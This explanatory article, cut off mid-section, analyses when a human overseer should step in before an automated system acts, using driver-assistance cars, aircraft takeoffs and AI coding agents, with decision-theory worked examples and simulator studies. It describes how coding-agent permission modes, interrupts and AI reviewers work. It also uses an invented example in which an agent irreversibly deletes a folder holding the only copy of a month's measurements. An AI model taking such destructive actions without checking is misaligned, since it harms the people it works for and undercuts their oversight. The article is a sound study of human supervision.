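# When a Human Overseer Should Preempt an AI Agent Rather Than Wait for It to Act

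## The overseer's timing problem

An overseer is a person who watches an automated system, steps in when needed, and is answerable for the result. Drivers oversee cars that steer and brake by themselves, control-room operators oversee chemical plants, and programmers have begun to oversee AI systems that write and run code. All of them sometimes notice a hazard, cannot tell whether the system will deal with it, and must decide whether to step in or wait. To preempt is to step in before the system has shown whether it will handle the hazard. Preempting may be needless or may spoil a correct action the system was about to take, but waiting may leave the overseer too little time to step in.

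Suppose a driver-assistance system is steering a car and controlling its speed on a motorway at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second. The driver sees a stationary car in the lane 200 metres ahead, and the system has not yet braked. It may have detected the stationary car and be about to brake, much as the driver would, or it may have detected nothing and will drive straight on.

In a second invented case, a programmer has asked a coding agent (a program in which an AI model does software work by itself) to make room on a full disk. The agent lists the largest folders and then writes that it will clear out old results. One of those folders holds the only copy of a month's measurements. The agent may open the folder, find the measurements and leave them alone, or it may run a command that deletes the folder in less than a second.

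In each case the overseer can see the hazard but is unsure whether the system will handle it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 paper on air traffic control, Dekker and Woods distinguished between anomalies and exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal or expected in the process, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception is a judgment that whoever is in charge of the anomaly is handling it badly, or is going to. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead has no reason to take over if the system is about to brake for it. The driver has to judge whether there is an exception before the outcome is visible.

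### Why late and never look alike

Suppose the motorway driver is travelling at 30 metres a second and hard braking slows the car by 8 metres a second every second. Stopping then takes 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres. If the driver needs half a second to get a foot onto the pedal, the car covers another 15 metres before braking begins. The driver must therefore start to act by the time the stopped car is about 71 metres away. This is the last effective moment, the latest time at which the overseer can start to act and still prevent the harm. A wet road would make it earlier and an empty lane to swerve into would make it later, so a real driver knows only roughly when it comes.

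Suppose the system could be any of three versions. A gentle version brakes at 3 metres per second squared and has to begin 150 metres from the stopped car. A late version brakes at 5 metres per second squared and begins at 90 metres. A blind version never detects the car and never brakes. If the system hasn't started braking by 150 metres, the driver can rule out the gentle version. The late and blind versions behave identically for the next 60 metres, which take two seconds. After the 90-metre point, the driver has about 19 metres, or six tenths of a second, to notice that the system hasn't braked and start moving to intervene. Even that assumes the driver knows the late version brakes at 90 metres. Without that figure, the driver can't tell from the absence of braking at 85 metres which version it is.

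The same problem arises in the coding case. An agent that will check the folder before deleting anything and one that will delete it without checking may both begin by listing folders and announcing a cleanup. Their behaviour differs only at the next command. If that command is the deletion, the overseer sees the difference too late, because stopping a delete command partway does not restore the files already deleted.

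The overseer can make a needless intervention, stepping in when the system would have handled the hazard, or can wait for a system that never acts. A silent failure is a case in which the system does not handle the hazard and gives no sign of it. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reserve it for a system that is not working as intended. They separate this from a declared limitation, such as a type of obstacle that the car's manual warns the sensors may miss. The distinction matters to an engineer or a court, but a driver at 85 metres sees the same thing either way. Both cases are silent failures in the wider sense.

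Dekker and Woods called this a double bind when they considered proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes and have controllers step in only when something went wrong. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify taking back authority that others now hold, but one who waits for the evidence takes over when the situation is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods added that early intervention makes it harder to learn, because it leaves no evidence of whether the intervention was warranted. If the motorway driver brakes at 120 metres, nobody in the car finds out what the system would have done.

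How long to wait depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which a formal calculation can set out, and on what the overseer can see. An intent signal is anything the system shows about what it has detected or what it will do next, such as an outline of the stopped car on the dashboard or the text of a command on the screen before the agent runs it. A good signal can help the overseer tell the late version from the blind version well before 90 metres. But a dashboard outline is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system may detect an object and still not brake for it.

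### Who has to act first

The overseer's time pressure depends on how designers divide the work between person and machine, and most of all on what happens if the person does nothing.

Under one arrangement, the system drives the car or runs the plant until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then issues a takeover request, a signal telling the human to take control. *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels of driving automation maintained by the engineering body SAE, calls this a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The person may have very little time to respond, but does not have to work out whether help is needed.

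Another arrangement is the approval prompt, a pause in which an agent waits for a person to allow or refuse its next action. If the programmer with the full disk gets a prompt showing the delete command, the measurements are safe until the programmer answers it. The programmer can take as long as needed to decide, but can still approve the wrong thing.

Under live supervision, the system keeps going unless somebody stops it. It doesn't pause for approval or warn the overseer of a hazard, so anything the overseer does is an unprompted intervention, and doing nothing amounts to consent. The timing problem is hardest here because the overseer must detect the hazard, judge the system's likely response, and find the last moment when intervening would still work, all while the system carries on.

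Some systems combine approval prompts with live supervision. A ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Dekker and Woods reprint, runs from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its supervisor. At one step the machine acts only if the supervisor approves, and at the next it acts unless the supervisor objects within a limited time. Dekker and Woods complained that the scale gives no guidance on how a person should decide when to step in, which is the hard part of the job.

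Cars show how much depends on the choice of arrangement. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which the 2021 edition named partial driving automation, the system supports both steering and speed, and the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the American road-safety regulator, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." A Level 2 car may sound a collision warning, but the driver must not rely on getting one. The invented motorway car is Level 2, so its driver bears the full burden of live supervision.

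At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, and the human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American car industry trade group, says that a person using a Level 3 feature does not have to watch the road or supervise the system, but must always be available to resume driving. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* adds that the user may get at least a few seconds to prepare after the car's request. Because the malfunction must be evident, the user has to respond to a burst tyre even without a request, but is not responsible for spotting an obstacle that the sensors have missed.

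These levels describe the role the design gives each party, regardless of what the people in the car are doing. The 2021 edition gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that manages speed. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Likewise, a Level 2 driver whose attention has wandered is still the overseer.

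### What a coding agent does between messages

Programmers who use coding agents can change a setting to switch between approval prompts and live supervision. Understanding what the setting does requires knowing how an agent works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's agent Codex. The program sends the user's request to a language model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as run a command. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the user. One turn runs from the user's request to that message. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and control returns to the user only at the end.

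A deletion in the middle of a turn is therefore one tool call among many, and the settings determine whether anyone sees it before it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for its agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets the agent delete files inside the working folder without asking. In auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a second AI model reviews most of the riskier actions in the user's place. Its default rules block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. These rules should cover the month of measurements, though Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety. A programmer who keeps the default settings will see few routine approval prompts, and so is for most purposes supervising live.

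Interrupting an agent means stopping it while it is working. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways for the user to step in. Pressing the Escape key stops the agent at once and cancels the running tool call. Typing a correction does not stop the agent, which reads the message only after the tool calls in progress have finished. A programmer who types "leave that folder alone" while the delete command is running is therefore too late to prevent the deletion.

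The overseer's timing problem does not follow from how capable the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and it sorts agents by the role left to the user. An "approver" answers approval prompts. Live supervision spans three other roles: a "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time, a "consultant" can pause the agent but not take control, and an "observer" mainly watches. The same agent could serve all of these users, and each would face a different timing problem.

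### What can be paused

A programmer who is unsure about a coding agent's next action can usually pause the agent between tool calls without making anything worse. The files stay as they are while the programmer reads what the agent was about to do, and the work resumes a minute later. Pausing can remove the deadline from the decision about whether to preempt, provided that the programmer is at the screen and presses the key in time. The driver of a car travelling at 30 metres a second on a motorway doesn't have this option, because stopping dead in the lane is itself dangerous. Closing the feed valve on a chemical reaction that gives off heat may not help either, because the reaction may go on heating.

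Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, argued that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising instead. A human can take over if the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, nobody should build the process.

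Software actions cannot always be undone or safely interrupted. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that this protection does not cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments, which put a new version of a program into use. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that one short call to an outside service may affect a live bank or hospital. To stop a payment, the overseer has to intervene before the agent sends the call. Pausing an agent halfway through reorganising a database may also leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

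### Little practice at the hard cases

Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, in the rare, hard cases. Skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator needs more skill than average during a takeover, because something is usually already wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions.

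Operators also know less about the current state of a plant when it is automated. An operator running a plant by hand knows what it is doing and where it is heading, but that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has to act on minimal information. With a lack of practice, the last effective moment to intervene also comes earlier, because a clumsy or hesitant response takes longer to work.

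Automation can also hide the evidence the overseer depends on. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady, so the overseer may not see the trend until it is beyond control. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, and asked that automatic systems "fail obviously" rather than silently. This is harder when the system misses a hazard altogether, such as a stopped car, because it has detected nothing that would trigger a warning.

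Better automation makes some of this worse. A system that seldom needs help gives its overseer little practice and little reason to expect trouble, and Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, concluded that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Bainbridge had in mind people who once controlled the process by hand, so the argument applies less well to a driver who still drives daily without assistance. It applies rather well to the programmer with the full disk, who needs to know what the folders contain and probably knows less about them after an agent has managed them for a year.

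## The decision in theory: what waiting costs and what it reveals

Whether an overseer should preempt depends on how likely the system is to fail and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the system will not handle the hazard. A needless intervention causes a loss c, which for the motorway driver might be a jolt to the passengers and an irritated driver behind. If the overseer waits and the system fails, the loss is L, here the damage from a crash. Suppose for now that stepping in always prevents the harm, and that it causes no loss when the system was going to fail.

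An overseer who steps in pays c only if the system would have coped, which has probability 1 − p, so the average cost is (1 − p)c. An overseer who leaves the system alone pays L with probability p, for an average cost of pL. Stepping in is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L)

If a crash is 100 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%, so a driver who is 98% sure that the car will brake should still step in. The driver only needs to know this ratio, not how bad each outcome is on its own. The threshold is much lower for the programmer with the full disk. Pausing the agent might waste a minute, while repeating a month of measurements might take 10,000 minutes of work, so even a 1 in 5,000 chance of deletion justifies a pause.

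### Why the rule applies at the last effective moment

An overseer whose estimate is above the threshold loses nothing by waiting if stepping in later would work just as well and have no greater drawbacks. The system may respond in the meantime, making intervention unnecessary, and if it doesn't, the overseer can still step in. The overseer should therefore compare p with the threshold at the last moment when intervention would still be effective, using everything learned by then.

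That moment is the time of the harm, minus the human response time, minus the time the action needs to take effect. The motorway driver sees the stopped car 200 metres away and would hit it 6.7 seconds later. Getting a foot onto the pedal takes half a second, and at this speed the brakes must come on 1.9 seconds before the expected impact. The driver can therefore wait 4.3 seconds before reaching the 71-metre point worked out earlier.

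The programmer might need two seconds to read a command and press Escape, which is longer than the deletion itself takes. The last moment to stop the deletion can therefore pass before the command appears on the screen. In that case, the programmer has to decide based on the agent's announcement that it will clear out old results.

When L is much larger than c, overseers who are unsure of these times should guess early, because acting half a second late can cause a crash, while acting half a second early loses only a little evidence. The rule also assumes that the overseer is watching, so how often to check on an agent that works for hours is a separate calculation.

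### What the overseer learns from silence

Suppose the system handles 95 of 100 hazards, c is 1 and L is 100. Preempting every time leads to 95 needless interventions and a total loss of 95, while never intervening leads to five failures and a total loss of 500. With no other information, the overseer should preempt every time, because the 5% chance of failure is well above the 1% threshold.

Now suppose that 90% of the system's successful responses begin before the last effective moment. On average, the overseer sees the system respond by then in 85.5 of the 100 hazards and can leave it alone. In the other 14.5, the overseer has seen no response. The system would have handled 9.5 of these late and would never have handled the other five. The chance of failure when there has been no response is therefore 5/14.5, or about 34%, compared with 5% across all hazards. An overseer who steps in only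 in these cases prevents all five failures and makes 9.5 needless interventions, compared with 95 for one who steps in every time.

This saving depends on when the system acts, so even a very reliable system can be a bad one to wait for. Suppose it handles the same 95 hazards but always starts after the last effective moment. The system has then not acted on any of the 100 hazards when the overseer has to decide. The chance of failure is still 5%, so the overseer must again preempt every time, at a cost of 95. Rain could put the motorway driver in this position. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 90 metres and the driver must start to act 105 metres from the hazard. The late version of the system begins braking at 90 metres, which the driver would see just in time on a dry road but 15 metres too late on a wet one.

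An intent signal can replace the missing evidence. Suppose the late-acting system shows an outline of the obstacle in 99% of the cases it will handle and in 2% of those it will not. Per 100 hazards, the outline is missing in 0.95 cases that the system would have handled and in 4.9 that it would not. If the overseer steps in only when the outline is missing, needless interventions add 0.95 to the expected loss. The remaining 0.1 failures, in which the outline appears but the car doesn't brake, add 10. The total is about 11, nearly as low as the loss from waiting for a system that acts early.

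Almost all of that cost comes from false reassurance. If the outline appeared in 10% of failures instead of 2%, the total would rise to about 51. Above roughly 19%, the driver would do better to ignore the display and brake every time, even if the outline still appeared in 99% of the cases the system handled. An outline that shows only detection could easily be this misleading. The 99% and 2% figures are invented, and interface tests are needed to find out how close real displays come to them.

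### When stepping in can go wrong

The calculation so far has assumed that intervening is harmless and always works, but some interventions hurt people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that an escalator's emergency button takes effect immediately, so pressing it without cause can injure riders. Such harm raises c. If a needless stop were 30% as bad as the accident it was meant to prevent, the threshold would be 30/130, or 23%, and a 5% chance of failure would no longer justify stopping.

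The loss from stopping an agent can also grow as a task proceeds, and waiting is harmless only while that loss stays the same. Suppose pausing a coding agent causes a loss of 1 before it starts reorganising a database and 20 when it is halfway through. In the example of the system that usually acts early, the overseer who waits for silence steps in 14.5 times. If each of those interventions left a half-finished task, the total loss would be 290, about three times the loss from preempting every time.

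Late action may also be harder to carry out. In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) had 75 drivers in a simulator resume control from an automated system shortly before the car ahead braked sharply. Drivers were more likely to crash if they started to brake or steer late relative to how fast the gap was closing, but taking a long time to resume control did not in itself make a crash more likely. If last-moment interventions fail in one out of ten cases where the system does nothing, waiting to see whether it acts leads to a loss of 9.5 from needless interventions and 50 from failed ones. The total of 59.5 is still lower than the 95 from preempting at once. If late interventions failed more than about 17% of the time, and early ones always worked, the overseer would do better to preempt at once.

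The overseer may also be worse at the task than the system. Suppose the overseer botches one intervention in 20 and causes the full harm, whether or not the system would have handled the hazard. Preempting all 100 hazards now costs 595, which is worse than never intervening. The chance of failure needed to justify intervening rises to about 6%, slightly above the overseer's error rate. Intervening when the system stays silent still makes sense, because the chance of failure is then 34%, and the total cost is 82. So an overseer who makes mistakes should wait for evidence in cases where a perfect one would intervene without it.

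Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, addressed the comparison between person and machine directly. They gave a criterion for deciding which of the two should have the job of detecting failures. It needs the chance that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the prior probability of failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. In the notation used here, whoever does the job has an average cost of

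p × (miss rate) × L + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × c

Whether a person or a machine is the better detector depends on the costs of misses and false alarms as well as their rates. Suppose a person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of cases where nothing is wrong, while a machine misses 20% and raises a false alarm in 1%. With the costs used above, the expected cost over 100 hazards is 69 with the person and 101 with the machine, so the person should have the job. If a false alarm cost 10 instead of 1, the totals would be 240 and about 110, and the machine should have it.

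To use the criterion, an analyst has to know both sets of error rates and assume that they hold for the next hazard, which is difficult when failures are rare. Time is not an input, although an analyst could count a detection that comes too late as a miss. Comparing the person and the machine separately may also mislead when they work together. *Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automated monitor as two detectors with partly correlated errors, where the person investigates after the monitor raises an alarm. Designers usually choose the alarm setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. The analysis found that this setting is not the best one for the pair, because the best setting depends on how the person responds to alarms.

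### What preempting hides

The loss of evidence that Dekker and Woods warned about matters here because the overseer needs to estimate p. In the example, an overseer who preempts all 100 hazards never sees what the system would have done. The record of interventions would look the same whether the 5% estimate was right, out of date, or wrong from the start. Each intervention ends without a crash, which an anxious overseer may take as proof that stepping in was necessary.

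Suppose a software update cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.1%. The new rate is below the threshold, so the overseer should leave the system alone, at an average cost of 10 per 100 hazards. An overseer who still believes the rate is 5% keeps preempting, at a cost of almost 100 per 100 hazards, and never sees evidence that would change this belief.

The overseer would have to watch the agent handle about 300 hazards in a row correctly to be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. If the update had changed nothing, the first failure would come after about 20 hazards on average, with a loss of 100. Few people would take that risk on a motorway, but a manufacturer can run the test on a track, and a programmer can run an agent on a copy of the disk.

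Waiting until the last effective moment recovers some of the evidence. With the system that usually acts early, the overseer sees 85.5 successful responses in every 100 hazards and learns that the system often copes. But the overseer intervenes whenever the system has not yet acted, and so never learns how many of those hazards the system was about to handle. If the maker fixed all five failures by having the system act late instead, the overseer would see no difference.

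### Who should decide when time is short

An overseer who hesitates at the last effective moment has in effect decided to wait. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki studied this problem in aircraft takeoffs. If an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilot must either abort or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to abort below a certain speed, called V1, and to continue at or above it. Inagaki (2003) notes in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin to stop.

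Inagaki's probability model assumes that the engine sensor can give a false alert, that the pilot may misread the situation or be unable to tell whether the alert is real, and that the harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. Under these assumptions, who should decide depends on speed. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, it depends on the situation. In an earlier paper on the same problem, Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

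Inagaki also calculated from the model that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the cockpit display changed. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and a pilot under pressure can misinterpret it. Inagaki therefore proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" directly. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did.

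A computer near V1 has a reading of the aircraft's speed and a fixed rule for what to do above or below V1. The motorway driver has no marker on the road at 71 metres, but can still decide beforehand what to do if unsure when the moment comes. With a threshold of 1%, being unsure is enough reason to brake.

Inagaki later reversed the usual roles with Thomas Sheridan, whose scale of automation appeared above. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, considered a computer that oversees a human driver. The car ahead slows rapidly and the driver has not braked. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the crash only if three things happen: the computer recognises the danger, it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver responds. Automatic braking needs only the first two. If the computer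 gets these right 95% and 99% of the time, and drivers respond to 80% of warnings, a warning prevents 75% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. (The percentages are invented, but the order is not: braking can never do worse than warning in this model.)

When the road is clear, the computer is equally likely to warn or brake by mistake, but the results differ. A false warning annoys the driver and may lead to distrust, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could make fewer false judgments by collecting evidence until the latest possible time, but Inagaki and Sheridan observe that this leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. A computer that waits for more evidence before warning the driver therefore has the same problem as a human overseer, but it must also allow for the driver's response time.

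The model assumes that errors in judging the road are independent of errors in judging the driver, and that a warning or the brakes will work whenever the computer triggers them. It leaves out how people feel about losing control. In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake themselves. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did.

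### Braking when an expectation fails

These calculations show when an overseer should step in, while psychologists use evidence-accumulation models to describe when people actually do. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence for an action over time and acts once the total reaches a boundary. A higher boundary represents more caution about acting. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic.

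For braking, the evidence is usually looming, which is the growth of the image of the car ahead on the driver's retina. The speed of that growth divided by the size of the image is called inverse tau. It is roughly 1 divided by the seconds left before collision, so it climbs steeply as the gap closes. Gustav Markkula proposed in 2014 that drivers brake when they have accumulated enough looming, rather than after a fixed reaction time or at a fixed level of looming. His model reproduced how drivers brake behind a slowing car, but it predicted braking too early behind a stationary one.

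Johan Engström and colleagues, including Markkula, added that in an emergency drivers respond to looming they did not expect. A driver approaching a red light behind other cars sees plenty of looming but expects it, and so isn't alarmed. In a 2024 study of evasive manoeuvres, Engström and colleagues found that drivers took longer to respond when surprising evidence took longer to build up, a pattern that a fixed reaction time doesn't capture.

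Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, applied the idea to drivers using adaptive cruise control. Their equation for the running total A is

dA/dt = kε − m + noise

and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. Here ε is the actual looming minus the looming the driver predicted, k is how strongly the driver responds to the difference, and m stands for all other evidence for and against braking. A driver controlling the speed without help with braking predicts no looming, so all of it counts. A driver who relies on adaptive cruise control predicts the looming that would occur if the system braked properly. Only the excess counts, the total grows more slowly, and the driver brakes later.

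The motorway example shows how large this delay could be. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted values of 4.8 for k and 0.025 for m. With those values and no noise, an unassisted driver who starts accumulating at 200 metres would begin to brake at about 161 metres. A driver who expects the gentle version of the system to brake at 150 metres has no surprise until then. If the system is blind, this driver begins to brake at about 57 metres, and stopping takes 56 metres. A driver who expects the late version begins at about 35 metres and crashes. The model was fitted to slowing cars, and these figures extrapolate well beyond them. The 161 metres is probably too early, given the trouble Markkula's model had with stationary vehicles. But the figures show why a driver who correctly expects a system to act late may be in more danger than one who expects it to act early.

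Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested their model on 49 drivers in a simulator. Each driver followed a van at 100 kilometres an hour, first with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, and then with adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system silently failed to respond the third and sixth times. Drivers braked later in these failures than they did with ordinary cruise control, and braked sooner in both conditions when the van slowed more sharply, as the model predicts. When asked what first alerted them to a failure, 27 drivers said the system had not handled the situation as they expected. Nine others had not noticed a failure.

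A rival explanation is that watching an automated system makes drivers less alert. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues represented this by keeping the driver's prediction at zero and lowering k. This version fitted the results somewhat better on a standard statistical measure, mainly because it allowed for more variation between drivers. But they had to refit k to the failures. The expectation model predicted the average delay using only values fitted to the drive with ordinary cruise control, which is a stronger test. Both explanations can be true.

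The wider evidence for accumulation is mixed. In several comparisons reviewed by Bontje and colleagues, accumulation models predicted response timing better than fixed delays or thresholds, but they did not consistently beat other kinds of model. Most of the 28 publications in the review did not test their models beyond the data used to fit them, and 23 share an author with the review. The review excludes takeovers from automation, so its support for accumulation comes from ordinary driving.

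None of these models explicitly includes the costs c and L. A driver might lower the boundary when a crash would be worse, but the equation doesn't require the driver to act by the last effective moment. The equation also assumes, for simplicity, that the driver knows exactly how the cruise control would brake. The drivers in the simulator had used the cruise control for only minutes, after a whole drive in which they had to respond to the braking van themselves. They also braked sooner in the second failure than in the first, apparently because they had stopped taking the system's response for granted. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues therefore warn that their model may underestimate the delay.

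## Experiments with drivers, with and without a takeover request

The worked examples assume that the motorway driver needs half a second to get a foot onto the pedal, which is reasonable for someone who is watching the road and ready to brake. Many experiments have measured how long drivers take when they are not ready and the car asks them to take over. Far fewer have omitted the request and let the driver decide whether to step in.

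### What a takeover time measures

In a typical takeover experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car steers and brakes by itself. The person plays a game or reads until the car issues a takeover request, usually a tone and a message. At that point a hazard is a known number of seconds ahead, called the time budget. Researchers measure the time from the request until the driver turns off the automation by braking, steering or pressing a button. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), drawing on 2019 reviews by Zhang and colleagues and by McDonald and colleagues, reports that most of these studies gave drivers seven seconds and issued the request just as the hazard came into view.

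Drivers take longer to intervene when they have a larger time budget. *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, cites a simulator experiment that Gold's group published in 2013. Drivers with a budget of five seconds intervened after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds after 2.89. McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. An average from a test with a generous time budget may therefore overstate how long a driver needs in an emergency.

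Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza timed the separate steps of a takeover on a test track. Their 33 drivers sat in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a person hidden in the back seat (the Wizard-of-Oz method). On average, the drivers glanced at the dashboard 0.8 seconds after the request and had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds. They switched off the automation after 4.4 seconds if the request came 9 seconds before an obstacle, and after 5.0 seconds if it came 18 seconds before. By McDonald's estimate, the nine extra seconds should have delayed this step by about 2.4 seconds. The actual difference was 0.6 seconds and may be due to chance, so the estimate probably doesn't hold for long time budgets.

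Most drivers finished these steps within about six seconds, but three took longer. One had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. The other two pressed the wrong spot or let go of the buttons too early. Takeover times usually have a tail of slow responses like these, as Eriksson and Stanton noted in 2017.

These measurements help determine the last effective moment. The motorway driver, travelling at 30 metres a second and needing half a second to get ready, had to start acting 71 metres from the stopped car. A driver who needed 2.7 seconds would have to start 137 metres away. Designers deciding how early a car should issue a request also need to know how long slower drivers take, because a request timed for the average driver comes too late for many others.

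But takeover times reveal little about the decision to preempt, because the request has already settled whether the system needs help.

### Taking control and avoiding the hazard

A driver can also take control quickly and then do nothing useful. In the simulator experiment described earlier, Louw and colleagues timed both the takeover and the response that followed. While the simulated car drove itself, they hid the road from some drivers behind light or heavy fog for 100-second periods. Some drivers also had a quiz or a memory task. When the fog and tasks ended, a symbol flashed to prompt drivers to look at the road and intervene if necessary. Three seconds later, the car ahead either braked hard or moved harmlessly away.

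Drivers who could see the road throughout and had no other task took over after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for those who had been in heavy fog without a task. Yet all five groups started a clear braking or steering manoeuvre at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds after the fog or task ended, so drivers with a clear view mostly held control for longer before acting.

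Sixteen of the 124 cases that Louw and colleagues analysed ended in a collision. In all sixteen, the driver began to respond when the closing speed divided by the gap was above about 0.3 per second, which means impact was less than about 3.3 seconds away at that closing speed. These drivers had only braked, while some who responded just as late avoided a collision by steering. The last moment at which a driver can prevent a collision therefore depends on the action as well as the hazard, and here it came sooner for braking than for steering.

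All 16 collisions happened the first time the car ahead braked hard in the automated drive, and none the second time. Drivers learn quickly from a scare, so an experiment that surprises each person once measures something different from one that surprises them several times. Half the drivers had already done a similar drive without automation, which may have prepared them for the braking car. Louw and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated the effect of automation.

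### An obstacle behind the lead car

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested drivers who received no takeover request. The participants were Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each supervised a Volvo that followed another car around a Swedish test track for 30 minutes, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a car or a full rubbish bag. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 hit the obstacle.

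Pipkorn and colleagues reconstructed the timeline in their 2021 analysis of the same drives. The obstacle first came into view 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, as the road passed through a curve and over a crest. The lead car hid it again with about 8 seconds left. With about 3.5 seconds left, the lead car began to move aside, and a second later the obstacle was in full view.

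That left little time to wait for evidence. If hard braking decelerates the car at 8 metres per second squared, as in the motorway example, the brakes had to come on about 1.2 seconds before impact. If reaching the pedal takes another half second, a driver relying on the brakes had to start acting 1.7 seconds before impact, only 0.8 seconds after the obstacle was fully visible. Drivers who steered instead had slightly longer. Drivers who recognised the obstacle at 11 seconds had much more time to decide what to do, if they remembered it while the lead car hid it.

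The drivers knew that they were responsible. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on the driver's duty to supervise and the car's limitations. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, between one day and two weeks before the drive. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and were shown a video of a driver dealing with one. Five of the 16 who read the manual crashed (31%), as did 16 of the 60 who had the training (27%). These rates are too close, in groups this small, to show whether the fuller training helped.

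Looking away from the road does not fully explain the crashes. The car reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away for too long, and video showed that all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. But inattention may have played some part earlier. Among the 60 trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

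Drivers described the overseer's timing problem in interviews. One who crashed said, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Another was about to steer but held back, expecting the car to do it. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

The group of 16 had already had a chance to learn that the car made mistakes. Halfway through the drive, it drifted into the next lane, and six of them did not correct it. Victor and colleagues suggest that this experience did not prepare drivers for a different kind of failure, or that drivers regained their trust within 15 minutes. Those who did nothing may also have learned that waiting works, because the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds.

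Some drivers may also have seen little danger. The obstacle was a balloon or a bag, there was no other traffic, and two members of the research team sat in the back. Some drivers who hit the bag said it was a controlled test and the collision probably would not have been dangerous. In the terms used earlier, they saw L as small, which makes waiting more reasonable. The 28% crash rate therefore cannot be applied to motorway driving, as Victor and colleagues warn.

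### Noticing without acting

Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to find when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They compared 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with 26 who reported low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

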